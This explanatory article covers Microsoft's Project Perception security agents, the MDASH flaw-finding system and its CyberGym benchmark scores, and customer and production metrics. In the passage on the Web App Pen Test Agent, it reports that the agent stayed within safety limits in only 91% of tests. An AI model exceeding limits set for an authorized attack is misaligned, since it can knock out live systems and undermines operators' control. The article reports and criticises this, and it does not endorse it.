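Most of the Perception examples are proposals, while the automatic changes come from Defender. Microsoft says its new Defender and Sentinel features build on "a shared foundation of signals, actuators, and coordinated response", so Perception's agents may be able to use the same connections. The boundary between the products is unclear. Microsoft announced vulnerability shielding as part of Defender, but Kovacs's article about Perception lists it among the features still in preview.

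Some actions, such as shielding, don't have to wait for a finished repair. Defender analyzes current threats and the organization's systems, then picks the narrowest protection it predicts will work. If Dana's laptop qualified, shielding might block attacks on the outdated browser until someone installed the update, but it wouldn't remove the leftover administrator role.

Removing that role is the obvious fix, but Microsoft's product page has no example of an agent doing this. The page is also inconsistent about what green agents do. They "remediate and harden" in the overview but "recommend actions to strengthen defenses" in the answers to common questions. The second description fits the documented examples better.

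It also fits Montenegro's July report that Microsoft had left repairs made without human approval out of the first preview. Microsoft planned to allow reversible steps, such as isolating a machine, without approval later in 2026, but riskier ones, such as patching it, would still need approval. In its November announcement, Microsoft still described isolating a device as a step the investigation agent recommends.

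Once a change takes effect, the sensors should record it and the graph should update. If an administrator removes Dana's role, the connection to the database disappears, and a red agent that searches again should no longer find the path. Microsoft calls the six layers together a "continuous learning system". Updating the graph would account for some of that learning, but Microsoft doesn't make clear in the launch post whether the models also learn from what happens in customers' systems.

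## What do the red, blue and green agents do?

Perception had eight named agents by late November 2026, according to *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), an article on the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it. On its product page, Microsoft refers to "three specialized agents" because it treats each color as one agent.

| Agent | Takes in | Produces | Status in November 2026 |
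| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recon (red) | Information about the organization's systems | A map of what attackers could reach, and its weak points | Generally available |
| Web App Pen Test (red) | A web application that the customer lets it attack | Flaws, with evidence and a severity rating | Preview |
| Triage (blue) | Alerts | A verdict on each alert, with reasons | Generally available |
| Attack Investigation (blue) | A confirmed threat | A timeline, a list of what the attacker compromised and a recommended response | Generally available |
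| Threat Intelligence (blue) | Articles about attackers | A structured list of their methods and traces | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring (blue) | Threat intelligence and the customer's past records | A proposed detection, with an estimate of how many alerts it would raise | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritization (green) | Known weak points | A ranking of what to fix first | Disputed |
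| Risk Reduction (green) | A weak point that needs attention | Proposed firewall changes, or a coordinated rollout of updates | Public preview |

Spcnet.it lists the Posture Prioritization Agent as generally available, but Kovacs's article lists only the four blue agents and the Recon Agent as released. The blog may be mistaken, or Microsoft may have released the agent without promoting it alongside the other five. The discrepancy matters little because, judging by its name, this agent ranks weak points and doesn't repair them. The Risk Reduction Agent, which arranges repairs, is still in preview.

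### Red agents

The Recon Agent maps an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker might be able to reach, and looks for exposures in it. At the shoe shop, the map might include the public website, Dana's leftover administrator role, and a forgotten test copy of the site. Finding the test copy would be useful because nobody is updating or watching it.

A map shows only that an attack might work. To find out whether it does, somebody has to try it, and that is the job of the Web App Pen Test Agent. "Pen test" is short for penetration test, an attack that an organization authorizes on its own systems. According to Spcnet.it, the agent looks for weaknesses in four areas:

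- **Authentication**, such as a login page that lets someone in without the right password
- **APIs**, the connections through which programs exchange data
- **Injection**, the type of flaw in the shoe shop's search box
- **Business logic**, meaning the rules of the business that the program is supposed to enforce

Ordinary scanning software tends to miss flaws in business logic. Suppose the shop's checkout accepts an order for minus two pairs of shoes and pays the customer for them. A scanner that looks for suspicious text or error messages would miss this, because every request is in the correct format and nothing crashes. Finding the flaw requires understanding how a shop is supposed to work. An AI model can probably identify the error, which is a good reason to use one here.

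For each flaw, the agent reports the affected part of the application, the severity and a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. Developers get many false warnings from scanners, so they are more likely to pay attention to a flaw they can reproduce.

In its November announcement, Microsoft says that red agents "find and validate potential paths to compromise". Customers who avoid preview features get the Recon Agent, which finds these paths, but they may not get much validation.

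The test results for the Web App Pen Test Agent are also mixed. Spcnet.it cites Microsoft's figures for a laboratory benchmark called Incalmo, on which the agent solved 31.0% of tasks on average, against 15.2% for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent still failed more than two thirds of the tasks, so if it finds no flaws in an application, that is weak evidence that the application is safe. In tests that set safety limits, the agent stayed within them 91% of the time. That rate would be too low for a human tester, because a careless test can knock out a system that people are using.

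### Blue agents

The Triage Agent reaches a verdict on an alert and explains its reasoning so that an analyst can check the evidence. Microsoft says the agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue.

This agent's verdicts don't change any of the customer's systems, but they determine which threats get a closer look. If this agent mistakes the attack on the shoe shop's database for a software update, the Attack Investigation Agent may never examine the attack. An analyst would find the error only by checking dismissed alerts, and this agent is supposed to save analysts from reading all of those.

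**Investigating an attack.** The Attack Investigation Agent takes over once triage has confirmed a threat. Microsoft describes its work in general terms, and with one alert about Dana's account it might go like this:

1. The agent starts from the alert. At 21:40, somebody used Dana's account from a country where the shop has no staff.
2. It queries other records connected to the account. These cover Dana's laptop, sign-ins, email and cloud services, as well as Active Directory, the system that many companies use to manage accounts on their own Windows networks.
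3. It puts the relevant events in order.
4. It works out what the attacker compromised, which here means the laptop, the account and the customer records.
5. It recommends a response, with the most urgent action first.

The timeline from the third step could be:

| Time | Event | Source | Raised an alert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | Dana opens a link in a fake invoice | Email | No |
| 14:05 | A program steals the data that keeps Dana signed in | Laptop | No |
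| 21:40 | Someone uses Dana's account from abroad | Sign-in records | Yes |
| 21:52 | The account copies the customer database | Cloud records | No |

Only one of the four events raised an alert, and it wasn't the most serious one. Copying the database didn't look suspicious by itself because Dana's role allows it. Microsoft says the agent considers relevant activity "even when it didn't generate an alert". If it looked only at alerts, it would miss the other three events.

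The shop should contain the account first, to cut off the attacker's access to the database, and then isolate the laptop, where the malicious program may still be running. If it only isolated the laptop, the attacker could keep copying records from a computer abroad. The agent recommends these steps but doesn't carry them out, so the account isn't contained until an analyst acts on the recommendation.

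**Turning news into detections.** The remaining two blue agents prepare for attacks that haven't happened yet. Security companies constantly publish articles about what attackers are doing, and few teams have time to read them all. The Threat Intelligence Agent turns such an article into a structured list, which Spcnet.it says includes:

- the attackers' behavior
- the matching techniques in the catalog kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit, so that different teams use the same names for them
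- indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a web address that the attackers used

Indicators are easy to search for, but they go out of date quickly because an attacker can get a new address in minutes. It is harder for attackers to change their behavior.

The Detection Authoring Agent writes detection rules in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching records. Before recommending a rule, the agent runs it on the customer's past records to estimate how many alerts it would have raised. An analyst then decides whether to switch the rule on.

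Spcnet.it gives a simplified example of such a rule, meant to catch someone who guesses passwords until one works. It flags an account that has more than 20 failed logins from one address within 15 minutes and also a successful login. However, the example doesn't require the successful login to come after the failures or from the same address. Suppose an employee changes their password and an office scanner keeps trying the old one. If the scanner fails 30 times within 15 minutes and the employee logs in as usual, the rule raises a false alert.

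A trial on last month's records would probably expose this problem, because the rule would have repeatedly raised alerts about the scanner. According to Spcnet.it, the trial is more valuable than the rule itself, which an experienced analyst could write in a few minutes. But the trial mostly measures false alarms. If nobody attacked the shop this way last month, the records can't show whether the rule would catch such an attack.

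### Green agents

The Posture Prioritization Agent is meant to rank the problems in an organization's "posture", the overall state of its defenses. According to Microsoft figures cited by Spcnet.it, the public list of known software flaws grew by more than 96,000 entries in 2026, compared with about 40,000 in 2024. Most of these flaws don't affect any given company, but the ones that do are still more than most teams can fix at once, so they need to be ranked.

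The Risk Reduction Agent comes closest to making repairs. According to Spcnet.it, it can, for example, propose new web application firewall rules on Azure Front Door and coordinate the installation of updates through Intune. Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives visitors' requests before they reach a website, and the firewall blocks requests that look like attacks. Microsoft's customers use Intune to manage their laptops and phones. The IT team keeps final control over deployment.

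The IT team has good reasons to keep that control. A firewall rule could protect the shoe shop's search box within minutes, long before a developer corrects the code. But a crude rule might block every search containing an apostrophe, because attackers often use that character to slip in database commands. This would stop many attacks, but also searches for "women's boots". An employee would probably spot the problem before switching the rule on, whereas an agent might detect only that the attacks had stopped.

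### A web application from warning to repair

At the shoe shop, the work in the launch demonstrations that Forrester describes might look like this:

1. **A warning arrives.** A security company reports that criminals are attacking online shops through their search pages. A blue agent extracts the important details and passes them to the red agents.
2. **Red agents look for a path.** They examine the shop's website, scan it for vulnerabilities and find that the search box passes text to the database without checking it. The database contains customer records, so there is something to steal at the end of the path.
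3. **Blue agents judge the path.** Anyone on the internet can reach the search box, so they rank the problem as urgent. They also write a detection, so that the shop gets an alert if someone tries the attack before the repair is ready.
4. **Green agents propose a repair.** They draft a change that makes the program treat whatever a customer types as plain text, and open a pull request on GitHub.
5. **A developer decides.** The developer reads the proposed change, tests it and either accepts or refuses it. If the developer accepts it, the change goes out with the next release.

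When people did all this work, the flaw stayed open for most of a week. The agents could remove the wait for an analyst, because the work starts from a news report rather than an attack. They could also shorten the developer's job by providing a draft and an explanation. They can't do much about the wait for a release unless the shop changes its schedule. If the shop releases code every second Monday, a repair that agents draft in ten minutes could still take two weeks to reach customers.

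In the July demonstration, blue agents ranked the possible attacks. By November, Microsoft had given this job to the green agents, which "identify the exposures that matter most". The change probably matters little to customers, who need the ranking whichever agent produces it.

The code repair is a bigger discrepancy. Neither of the two green agents that Spcnet.it names writes code, and the article attributes automatic pull requests to MDASH, which is also still in preview. Microsoft may have kept code-writing in Perception without giving it a named agent. If not, a customer who wanted to repeat the launch demonstration in November would have needed MDASH to repair the code and the Web App Pen Test Agent to test the website properly, and neither was generally available.

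### From "fix" to "recommend"

Microsoft's descriptions of the green agents became more modest between July and November, though not consistently. At the launch, officials said the agents would "fix and remediate", according to Directions on Microsoft. In Montenegro's summary, they "take corrective action", and in a July security news roundup, Microsoft wrote that they "harden what's found". All three phrases suggest that an agent makes the repair.

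In later descriptions, people do more of the work. Microsoft's *Introducing the Project Perception Community* (2026), a post from 4 November, advertised a live session called "From Exposure to Protection". According to its description, the agents would get as far as "a prioritized plan for protection", which somebody would still have to carry out. Two weeks later, when Microsoft announced general availability, it wrote that green agents "coordinate remediation". In the FAQ on its current product page, it says they prioritize risks and "recommend actions".

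Microsoft also changed the slogan at the top of its *Project Perception* product page. During the preview, it ended with "You set the strategy; the agents carry the load." It now ends with "You set the guardrails and approve high-impact actions." But Microsoft hasn't dropped the stronger claim, because it promises in both versions that the agents "remediate" continuously.

The July phrases seem to have described what Microsoft wanted the green agents to do eventually, and the later ones are closer to what they do now. Montenegro had already reported in July that the first preview would not include repairs without human approval, so the change in wording doesn't really suggest that Microsoft took abilities away from the agents.

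In the documented examples, the green agents don't complete any repair alone. A developer makes the final decision on their code changes, and the IT team makes it on their firewall rules and updates. Agents may be able to make smaller changes on their own, since Microsoft promises human approval only for critical or "high-impact" actions and its product page doesn't define either term.

### The gap between finding and fixing

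Microsoft promises a continuous cycle in which red agents find a weakness, green agents get it fixed and the search begins again. By late November, most of the finding part was generally available, with agents that could find weak points, judge alerts, investigate attacks and propose detections. The agent that arranges repairs was still in preview, and people had to finish its work.

Customers arguably need more help with fixing flaws than with finding them. According to Microsoft figures cited by Spcnet.it, organizations fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2025, and about 29 million internet-facing services that use the programming language PHP were still exposed almost two weeks after a flaw was disclosed. The article concludes that the main problem is people's limited capacity for triage.

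The first figure suggests a different problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes the catalog for free and includes a flaw only if attackers have already used it, so CISA has in effect done part of the triage for everyone. A company still has to work out whether it uses the affected software, but there is little doubt that the flaw is dangerous. If most of these flaws remain open anyway, much of the delay must come after triage, when somebody has to test the update, find a time to install it and accept the risk that it breaks something.

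Finding more flaws could make the backlog longer. Suppose people find four flaws a week at the shoe shop, and its developers can review and release five repairs a week, so they keep up. If red agents raise the number of flaws found to 20 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week. Draft repairs from green agents would help if they let the developers review more repairs, but the developers would need to release four times as many to keep up. Otherwise, the main benefit would come from ranking the flaws, because the shop could fix the five most dangerous ones each week.

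Scott Woodgate, general manager of Microsoft Security, told CRN in July that Project Perception would let security firms go beyond running a security operations center and "remediate more issues faster" at a time when they can't hire specialists quickly enough. Whether it does will depend heavily on the Risk Reduction Agent.

In the meantime, Defender's vulnerability shielding, still in preview, offers temporary protection. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026), 38% of critical exposures from Patch Tuesday, the company's monthly update release, stay unpatched for more than five days.

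Shielding works automatically but doesn't fix the flaw. It probably would not have helped with the shoe shop's search box, because Microsoft presents it as protection until a patch is released, and no software company will release one for code the shop wrote itself.

Microsoft announced a similar product for its cloud, Azure Adaptive Virtual Patching, on the same day. Microsoft's *The patch window is closing. Put time back on the defender's side* (2026) calls it "autonomous, adaptive defense". A virtual patch generally blocks an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program, much like the firewall rule for the search box.

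It makes sense for Microsoft to automate temporary protection before permanent repairs, because an administrator can usually remove a troublesome block in a few minutes, while a bad update to an online shop's checkout page could cost the shop a day of sales. But people may stop worrying about a flaw once something is blocking it. A team with 200 open flaws will naturally leave the shielded ones until last, and protection that Microsoft designed for a few days may then have to last for months.

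## What does the 96% benchmark score measure?

At the July launch, Microsoft reported a score of 95.95%, which it usually rounds to 96%, on a benchmark called CyberGym. The score is the share of tasks in which MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws in source code, crashed a program. No Perception agent took the test. In August, Microsoft clarified that the score also counts crashes caused by a different flaw from the one in the task. Under the benchmark's original rule, MDASH scored 90.4%.

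### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which they built at the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The flaws all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and reports those that cause trouble. Developers have since fixed every flaw in the set.

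In each task, an agent gets the program's source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. The agent has to produce an input, such as a damaged image file, that triggers the flaw. It can try an input, see what happens and try again. The typical project has almost 400,000 lines of code.

Software grades each input by running it on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks that deliberately crash a program when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. If it crashes both, it has triggered something other than the flaw the developers fixed.

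The tasks are difficult. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and the best AI system they tested solved only 22% of the tasks. By May 2026, MDASH had reached 88.45%.

The description makes the tasks much easier. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with it and 3.5% without it. MDASH also depended on the description. Microsoft found that 82% of the cases in which MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code came from tasks whose descriptions named no function or file.

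### One task under three rules

Suppose the shoe shop resizes its product photos with an open-source image program. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each photo's caption, and a longer caption spills over into memory that holds something else. The developers fix this by cutting captions off at 64 bytes. In the CyberGym task, the agent gets the old code and a sentence about long captions, and it submits two files:

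- **File A** has a 200-byte caption. The old version crashes and the fixed version doesn't.
- **File B** has a short caption, but it claims to be 5,000 pixels wide and contains data for only 10. Both versions read past the end of the data and crash, because the developers never noticed this second flaw.

File A does what the task requires. File B sets off a real flaw, but the wrong one. In a note dated 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, list three ways of scoring such results:

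| Rule | What the agent needs | MDASH's score | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-crash | File A or file B | 95.95% | 1,446 |
| Target (any-of) | File A among its submissions | 90.4% | About 1,362 |
| Final submission (new in July) | File A as its one chosen answer | 86.3% | About 1,300 |

In about 84 tasks, then, MDASH crashed the program without reproducing the described flaw. In about 60 more, it seems to have found a correct input but chosen another as its final answer. Microsoft also removed doubtful crashes that the marking software might have accepted by mistake, which may account for some of those 60.

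A file like B can still be valuable. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions of programs, and 35 of these also crashed the latest versions. The 35 led to nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the programs for an average of 969 days. But finding any flaw in an old program is easier than finding the one described, and a score that combines the two doesn't distinguish them. UK Government BEIS's *CyberGym*, another version of the test, reports them in separate columns.

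### The comparison with rivals

At the launch, Microsoft showed MDASH's 95.95% next to four rival scores. Infosecurity Magazine lists these as 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos, 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.2% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. In its original launch post, Microsoft put MDASH "+12 points above Mythos".

The rivals' scores probably follow the stricter target rule. In May, the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues keep on the benchmark's website ranked systems by how often they reproduced the target flaw, and an August copy of the leaderboard lists the same 83.8% for Mythos. If so, MDASH's lead over Mythos shrinks from 12 points to 6.6, and its lead over GPT-5.5 Cyber from about 10 points to just under 5. Using MDASH's 86.3% would shrink the leads further but could be unfair to Microsoft, since the rivals may not have had to choose a single answer.

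Microsoft later removed the 12-point claim from the launch post and labeled the 96% as an any-crash score. The chart with all five scores is still on Suleyman and Gallot's page, above the note explaining why the scores don't match. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), a June post about MDASH, had already labeled an earlier result "96.5% (any crash)".

By August, MDASH had also lost first place. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a post by a security company about its own system, gives these leaderboard scores:

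| System | Builder | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| Wiz Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

Microsoft gives two figures for the target flaw, 90.4% and 86.3%, and the 91.0% for MDASH matches neither. It is close to the 90.4%, and Microsoft's removal of doubtful crashes might explain the difference. The 86.3%, which Microsoft says is the leaderboard figure, follows the newer rule.

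The systems at the top combine several models with a lot of other software, while the OpenAI and Anthropic entries are named after single models. GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* made the same distinction in May. So MDASH's lead over Mythos is evidence that Microsoft built a good system around its models, but not that it has a better model. TrendAI's system mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, but about 30% of its successful inputs came from older methods that didn't use an AI model.

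TrendAI also saved inputs that worked and reused them on related tasks, over 60 rounds of development. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it makes a high score a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar code. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by another security company, depthfirst, argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. It adds that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the tasks, such as a description that doesn't match the fix. Companies therefore shouldn't choose between products based on a difference of a few points at the top of this leaderboard.

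### What the new model contributed

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a version of Microsoft's coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, trained further for security work. It has 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 5 billion of them at a time, so it takes little computing power to run. Microsoft offers it only inside MDASH, to customers it has approved.

According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), MDASH's score rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when the new model replaced 80% of the existing ones. That comparison overstates the new model's contribution, because MDASH had already reached 96.5% under the any-crash rule in June, before Microsoft announced the model. Microsoft had rebuilt the system since May, for example by improving its map of which parts of a program call which others, but had kept the same AI models so that it could measure the effect of the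 rebuilding.

The score fell slightly from June, as the number of missed tasks rose from 52 to 61. The 88.4% was probably also a target score, since the leaderboard ranked target scores in May. If so, the comparable score is 90.4%, a rise of two points instead of seven and a half.

The new model's main achievement seems to be that MDASH can rely mostly on a small model and still perform almost as well as before. For a company that scans millions of lines of code every week, this could matter more than a few extra benchmark points.

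### Half the cost of what?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the small model handles about 90% of queries and GPT-5.4 handles the other 10%, although David Weston told Axios that the small model does roughly 95% of the work. Suleyman said GPT-5.4 is around ten times larger, but it isn't clear whether he was comparing total parameters or only those in use at one time, which largely determine the running cost.

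If cost rises in proportion to size, a query costs 1 unit on the small model and 10 on GPT-5.4. Sending 100 queries to GPT-5.4 would then cost 1,000 units. The 90/10 split would cost 90 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 190 units, or 81% less.

Microsoft claims a saving of almost 50%, mainly because it starts from a cheaper setup. Suleyman and Gallot compare the new version with an MDASH that ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, so the old version presumably didn't use its most expensive model for everything. Hard queries may also take more work than easy ones, which would reduce the saving because GPT-5.4 still handles them. The table shows how much these assumptions matter:

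| Assumption about 100 queries | Old cost | New cost | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 used to handle all of them | 1,000 | 190 | 81% |
| The same, but each of the 10 hard queries takes five times as much work | 1,400 | 590 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 used to handle 30, and a model as cheap as the new one handled 70 | 370 | 190 | 49% |

The 30/70 split is invented, and other combinations would also give about 50%. But it shows that Microsoft's figure is compatible with a small model far cheaper than GPT-5.4.

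The figure doesn't support a broader claim on the same page, that MDASH delivers its results "at 50% of the cost of leading models". Suleyman and Gallot describe only a comparison with Microsoft's own earlier setup, and they give no cost in dollars. TrendAI reports about $6,000 in AI fees for its whole run, or roughly $4 for each task it solved. A similar figure from Microsoft would let customers compare the two.

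### Finding flaws without a hint

MDASH's results on Microsoft's own code are better evidence of its usefulness than its CyberGym score, because nobody had described the flaws in that code to it. In one test, Microsoft ran MDASH on a sample program that it uses to interview security researchers. The program contains 21 deliberate flaws, and MDASH found all of them without a false alarm. Microsoft has never published the code, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

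Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since reported. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. These results may somewhat overstate how well MDASH finds new flaws, because Microsoft designed its agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, and wrote a special add-on for the first component.

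The 16 new Windows flaws that Microsoft announced in May don't have this problem. One was in the service that sets up encrypted connections between computers. When a message arrived in pieces, the service copied its record of the message, but the original and the copy both pointed to the same block of memory. The service later released that block twice, once for each record. Releasing memory twice can let an attacker take control of a program, and an attacker could trigger this error by sending only two packets of data.

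The code behind this mistake was spread over six files, so an agent reading only one of them would have missed it. The best clue was that the same program handled a similar copy correctly elsewhere. Microsoft designed MDASH's auditor agents to detect such differences. The agents that debate each possible flaw run on different models. If one model flags a possible flaw and another can't refute it, MDASH treats the finding as more credible.

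In June, Microsoft listed ten more Windows flaws that MDASH had helped find, two rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft had also studied the 52 CyberGym tasks that MDASH missed. In 34 of them, MDASH reached the final stage but couldn't build an input that worked, often because the program accepted only complicated file formats. Microsoft says this stage is also the main bottleneck in real use.

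### From source code to a customer's network

Even a perfect CyberGym score would reveal little about most of Perception's work. Microsoft says in *Unified AI Defense* that MDASH "is not a general SOC platform" and marks it as having no role in alert triage.

**Triage** requires an agent to recognize when nothing is wrong. CyberGym doesn't test this, because every task contains a flaw and the agent knows that from the start. Suppose the shoe shop gets 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent that called every alert an attack would catch all 10, but its 990 false alarms would make it useless.

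**Investigation** produces no crash that would confirm the agent's answer. In Dana's case, a wrong account of the attack might have looked as convincing as the correct one.

CyberGym doesn't test **repair**, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work, along with web applications. It covers only flaws in how programs use memory, mostly in programs written in C and C++, so it wouldn't include the flaw in the shop's search box.

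Newer tests go further. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find, prove and fix 920 flaws. Vals AI checks that a fix stops the original crash and that the repaired program behaves like the developers' fixed version on hidden inputs. This should catch a repair that stops an attack by breaking a useful feature. Both tests are about code, but the Risk Reduction Agent proposes firewall rules and coordinates updates.

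Microsoft's model card includes results from tests closer to a SOC's work. Without the rest of MDASH, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 0.553 on a threat intelligence test and 0.33 on a malware analysis test. It would probably do better alongside other models, but these scores are a reason not to assume that its success with source code will carry over when Microsoft brings it into Perception.

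## How well do the agents perform in working security teams?

Microsoft has published two customer cases from the Perception preview, both successful. It has published far more data about two related agents in Defender, one that looks for hidden parts of attacks and one that sorts suspicious emails. The Defender studies are a better guide to what customers should expect because they report mistakes as well as successes, though neither tested Perception's agents in their current form.

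### TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises

Both cases come from Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026), a post from 11 November about the Attack Investigation Agent.

One weekend, a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run a company's applications) began raising alarms at TÜV SÜD, which inspects and certifies products and industrial systems and has more than 30,000 employees. An administrator and an analyst worked on the problem for about two hours, then started the agent, which returned a result in about 15 minutes. Karsten Bode, an IT security architect at the company, said the team could use the findings to resolve the issue and that the agent saved "additional hours of investigation".

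Microsoft sums this up as cutting a two-hour investigation by two people to 15 minutes, which isn't quite what Bode described. The team hadn't finished after two hours, so nobody knows how long it would have needed without the agent, and the real saving could be larger. But by then the team also knew a lot about the incident, so it could probably judge the agent's answer faster than an analyst who was new to it.

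Insight Enterprises, a technology services company, compared the agent's findings with its own. One case was a ClickFix attack, in which a fake error message persuades someone to run a harmful command. The agent reached the same conclusions as the security team and saved about 30 minutes on work that normally takes around 90. This is a better test than TÜV SÜD's because the team could check the agent's findings against its own, but Microsoft gives figures for only one case, and Insight is a major Microsoft partner.

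Will Pocknell, Insight's director of cybersecurity, also uses Perception's MCP server to start several investigations at once. This could matter more than the 30 minutes. If an investigation takes an hour but needs only ten minutes of an analyst's attention, one analyst can oversee several in that hour.

Neither case was a controlled trial, in which incidents are randomly assigned to be handled with or without the agent. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, so an agent that failed on half of its incidents could still produce two cases like these.

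### What 1,088 graded alerts show

The most detailed figures are for the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent (DTDA), a part of Security Copilot that runs in the background for tens of thousands of Defender customers. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), by two Microsoft researchers, describes how the agent works and reports 120 days of results.

DTDA looks for parts of an attack that the existing alerts missed. In Dana's case, only the login from abroad raised an alert, so the agent would start there and try to discover that someone had copied the customer database. It works roughly like this:

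1. The agent picks up an incident that Defender has ranked as important.
2. It chooses which records to search, and looks up the users, devices and addresses in the incident.
3. It selects promising new names from the results and searches once more.
4. An AI model proposes explanations, including harmless ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. A second round follows up on what the first one found.
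5. If the agent finds malicious activity that no alert covers, it writes a new alert. Software blocks alerts that lack evidence or repeat what the analyst already knows.

| Measure | Result | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New alerts that customers graded as correct | 80.1% | 1,088 alerts from 208 organizations |
| Incidents in which the agent raised a new alert | About 15% | Incidents it investigated |
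| Median time for one incident | 28 minutes | Jobs with a single incident |
| Median cost of the AI model | $2.04 | 90,000 incidents |
| Jobs that failed | 0.38% | More than 236,000 jobs |

Customers graded 871 of the agent's alerts as correct and 217 as false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when a break-in can look much like an employee logging in from an unusual place.

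Customers chose which alerts to grade, and only 208 organizations graded any. Analysts might have graded only the alerts that helped them, or only the ones that annoyed them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The ten most active organizations supplied 23% of the grades, so a few customers didn't dominate the sample.

A bigger weakness is that precision doesn't account for missed attacks, since it covers only the alerts that were raised. To estimate the misses, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one stage of each attack, and checked whether DTDA could find the activity behind them in the raw records. With GPT-5.4, DTDA found about two thirds of that activity, and 97% of its alerts were correct.

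Ten incidents allow only a rough estimate. The test may also have been easier than real work, because Microsoft's products had already detected the activity before the researchers hid the alerts. Activity that no existing rule detects could be harder to find.

The failure rate counts only jobs that broke down, so an investigation that ran smoothly but reached the wrong conclusion counts as a success. The $2.04 cost leaves out storage and ordinary computing. One investigation in 20 cost more than $7.82 for the model alone.

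Collecting and condensing the records took 89% of the running time on average. In a 28-minute investigation, that would take about 25 minutes and leave three for the AI model's analysis, so a model that worked twice as fast would save only a minute and a half. This supports Microsoft's decision to give Perception's agents a shared map, since an agent could start its analysis sooner if the records were already joined. DTDA itself builds a new timeline for each incident.

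The Attack Investigation Agent's cost and speed are probably comparable to DTDA's, since the two do similar work on much the same records. DTDA's precision is a poor guide to the Triage Agent's, because DTDA doesn't do triage and starts only from incidents that Defender has ranked as important.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these figures. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* reports that almost none of Microsoft's competitors had released comparable data on precision, cost or failures.

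### What "80% of alerts" means

Microsoft's main claim for the Triage Agent also uses a figure of about 80%, but for the share of alerts the agent can triage. Microsoft's November announcement gives this as "about 80% of alerts in a typical Microsoft Defender queue", with an asterisk after "queue". Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the estimate is based on an analysis of about 8 million alerts and doesn't guarantee the same result for every customer. Spcnet.it also attributes the estimate to this analysis.

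Eight million alerts are more than enough to estimate how much of a queue the agent can take on. But the 80% figure is the share of alerts that get a verdict, and neither article reports how many of those verdicts were right.

Take the shoe shop's 1,000 alerts again, with 10 real attacks among them. The agent handles 800 alerts, including eight of the attacks, and analysts handle the other 200. Here are three imaginary agents that all fit Microsoft's claim:

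| Agent | Attacks caught, out of 8 | False alarms | Correct verdicts, out of 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every attack | 8 | 40 | 760 (95.0%) |
| Misses two attacks | 6 | 40 | 758 (94.8%) |
| Calls everything harmless | 0 | 0 | 792 (99.0%) |

The third agent is useless, yet it has the highest share of correct verdicts. The first two differ by only 0.2 percentage points in that share, even though one of them lets two attackers through. When attacks are this rare, a customer needs to know how many the agent caught, which can't be determined from the share of alerts it handled or the share it judged correctly.

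Handling 80% of the alerts may also save much less than 80% of the work, because the agent probably handles the more routine ones. If it handles 800 of 1,000 alerts at five minutes each, and the other 200 take half an hour each, it saves 4,000 of 10,000 minutes, or 40%.

**What a missed attack costs.** The second agent in the table dismisses 754 alerts and misses two attacks. If an analyst's time to read each alert costs $10, the agent saves $7,540, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than $3,770 on average. Freitas and Gharib, citing IBM, put the average cost of a data breach at $4.4 million in 2024. If even one missed attack in 1,000 led to a breach like that, the average miss would cost $4,400, and paying an analyst to read the alerts would have been cheaper.

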